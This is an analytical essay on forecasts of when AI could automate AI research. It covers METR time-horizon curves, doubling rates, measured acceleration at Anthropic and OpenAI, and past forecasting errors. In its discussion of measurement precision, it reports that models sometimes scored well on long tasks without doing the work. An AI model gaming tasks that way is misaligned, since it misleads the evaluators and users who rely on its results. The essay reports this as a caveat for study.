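Many of the early dates rest partly on a trend that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has measured. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's 50% horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes.

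Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's estimates for the best public models of February and March 2026. Their 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and their 80% horizon about an hour and a half. The curve through those two points also gives a rough idea of what happens at higher success rates:

| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 95% | About 9 minutes |
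| 99% | About 45 seconds |

The last two rows are only approximate because they rely on extrapolating the curve a long way. But for an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time, the horizon is clearly much shorter than the headline figure.

### From a day's work to a month's

A working month is about 167 hours. In spring 2026 METR thought the companies' internal models had probably reached time horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% success and three to four hours at 80%. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167 / 16)).

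How long that takes depends on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. METR (2026) found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but recent progress has been faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

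| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months, at 3.6 each | Months, at 4 each | Months, at 7 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, spring 2026 | 3.4 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, spring 2026 | 5.8 | 21 | 23 | 40 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | 2.1 | 7 | 8 | 14 |

At four months per doubling, the first and third rows both give a date of about the middle of 2027. The date for 80% success is early 2028. If doubling slowed to its old pace of once every seven months, the 80% horizon would not reach a month until the second half of 2029.

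The measurements are too imprecise to support dates as exact as these. METR's range for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 61 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, more than the whole extrapolation from 16 hours to a month. It is so wide partly because METR had few long tasks and had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more. The other times were estimates. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, mostly because models had found ways to score well without doing the work.

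METR has since added longer tasks. Its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

The trend might also change pace. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a common argument that it will speed up, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider disagreement over whether the trend will speed up a serious weakness of forecasts based on horizons. They add that nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up.

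### Work that is harder to mark

METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A researcher makes many such judgements in a month of work, so a model could reach a horizon of 167 hours and still be unable to do the researcher's job.

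In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's Capabilities Index.

The best data on real work come from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

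| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve has become flatter. The agents now sometimes complete long tasks that were beyond them in March, though they are not much more reliable on short ones. These estimates are rough because they rest on two task lengths, and the 80% horizons are far below the shortest tasks in the table.

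It does roughly match an estimate by Ramez Naam, a critic of the early dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at around 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and around 9 minutes at Google. METR-style forecasts for comparable models were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

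Part of the gap arises because METR times people with general skills, and Naam notes that an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a factor of ten at OpenAI, a factor of about three remains, which is less than two doublings. OpenAI's staff may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's stronger point is the slow growth at 80%, because a company can't hand over its research to agents that need constant checking.

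### Has AI sped up AI research?

Good's intelligence explosion depends on skill at AI research, which is why the forecasters in the table pay so much attention to one company's research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have gained points on an internal version of Epoch's index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause this. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

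This changes one of the main arguments for later dates. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of that report called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for doubling the pace of progress. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

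There are good reasons not to treat the doubling as settled:

- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out.
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Both caveats are METR's own, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).
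- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Naam also argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding can be consistent with METR's, which ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in every other input.

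OpenAI's figures support the sceptics here. According to the Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. The two versions may not be exactly comparable, but a doubling of the rate across the whole industry ought to be easier to see.

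An earlier acceleration had a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can speed up progress once without starting a loop.

### How strong the loop would have to be

If METR is right, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra's argument starts from the fact that AI progress has two main sources, more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to supply a share f of progress, and the compute part has not sped up. To double the total, algorithms have to improve k times as fast, where:

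(1 − f) + f × k = 2, so k = 1 + 1/f

If f is a half, k is 3, and if f is two-thirds, k is 2.5. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times as much, because researchers who go faster use up the easy ideas sooner.

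In informal polls, Anthropic employees said they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. The agreement with Cotra's figure proves little, because the polls are very weak evidence, according to METR, and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for a third instead of a half, the range of 4 to 9 would become 8 to 27.

Nobody yet knows whether the acceleration will feed itself. Suppose AI now makes two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The time needed for the next eight old-style years depends on what each two-year block of progress does to the speed:

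| After each block, the pace | First block | All four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| Rises by one old-style year per year | 1 year | 2.6 years |
| Stays the same | 1 year | 4 years |

In the first row the blocks take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, so any number of them would fit into two years. This is the simplest form of Good's explosion, and in reality something would run out before the two years were over. In the last row there is no explosion. All three rows have the same first year, so we can't tell which one we are in from a single year of doubled progress, even if METR has measured it perfectly.

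Lifland and colleagues' simple models put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model, adjusted to match METR's result, gives a median of February 2027. These models share much of their evidence, and most of it comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

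### Reasons to expect it later

The most important obstacle may be what researchers call taste, the ability to pick ideas worth testing. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the company's pre-training specialists had developed ideas with its coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another believed he still had better taste than the AI but was not at all sure this would last.

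If AI can run a hundred experiments for every one a person could run, it may succeed even if it chooses them less well. But experiments use computing power, which is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth continued for a year, the median researcher would be using over $780,000 worth a day, so growth has to slow unless prices fall very quickly.

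The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027 for a related reason. Companies got large gains by expanding a kind of training that had used little of their computing budget. Once it takes up a large share, each further tenfold increase is expensive and needs chips and power stations that take years to build. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and automated researchers would be trying to find them. Cotra's square root concerns whether they could do so with a limited supply of computing.

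Yann LeCun thinks language models will never lead to human-level intelligence, however much computing power they get. Even if he is right, language models might speed up the search for whatever replaces them. But they would then need to help invent a new approach instead of improving the present one, and inventing one takes more research taste than OpenAI's researchers have so far credited to AI.

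Governments and companies could also choose to slow AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they are campaigning for one. If they succeed, their dates will be wrong, but that won't necessarily mean the forecasts were bad.

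### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better, which is far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

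That was one of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Across all 38, the two groups did about equally well, and much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Forecasts missed again in 2026, when leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Even people who expected fast progress were too cautious. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

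The three events are not independent, because fast progress in AI makes all of them more likely. Multiplying their probabilities (0.023 × 0.05 × 0.04, or about one in 22,000) therefore understates the chance of all three happening and exaggerates how badly the forecasters did. People are also more likely to remember misses like these than accurate forecasts.

The tournament is better evidence, since its organisers fixed the questions in advance and counted all the answers. The AI Impacts surveys are also informative, because their forecast date for machines that can do every task has moved earlier in each edition since 2022. Three surveys are too few to be sure of a pattern, but forecasters who keep being surprised in the same direction have a reason to revise their dates now rather than wait for the next survey.

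### Predictions that failed the other way

Other early forecasters shared Good's optimism. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that within 30 years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence.

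Today's forecasters have years of measurements from systems that already do valuable work, which these men lacked. But Simon had evidence too, because he and his colleagues had built a program that proved theorems in logic. He expected programs to do the rest of human thinking before long. He was making much the same inference that is in dispute now, from tasks with clear right answers to everything else.

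Forecasters have recently expected AI to succeed at contests, benchmarks and proofs later than it did. In these tasks, a computer or an answer key can mark the work. The early optimists were too early in expecting AI to match human ability as a whole. Because these errors concern different abilities, the recent ones are a strong reason to predict earlier dates for tasks that are easy to check, but a weaker reason to do so for other tasks.

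AI research lies between the two, because a benchmark can show whether a new model is better but not which idea should get the next month's computing power. A Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 is a serious possibility. Giving it only a 5% chance probably repeats the mistake of 2022, but giving it 90% requires explaining how agents that can reliably do only about 15 minutes of real research will be running the whole process in two years.

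A generally superhuman system is less likely by any given date than a superhuman AI researcher, because it must also surpass humans at nearly everything else. Mowshowitz expects that further step to be quick, since a superhuman researcher could build better AI. If a forecaster gives the researcher a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and the further step a 50% chance of following within two years, the chance of both by the end of 2030 is at least 25%. It is higher if the forecaster allows for the researcher arriving after 2028 and the further step still being completed by the end of 2030. This estimate is far above that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and far below those of the most alarmed forecasters in November.
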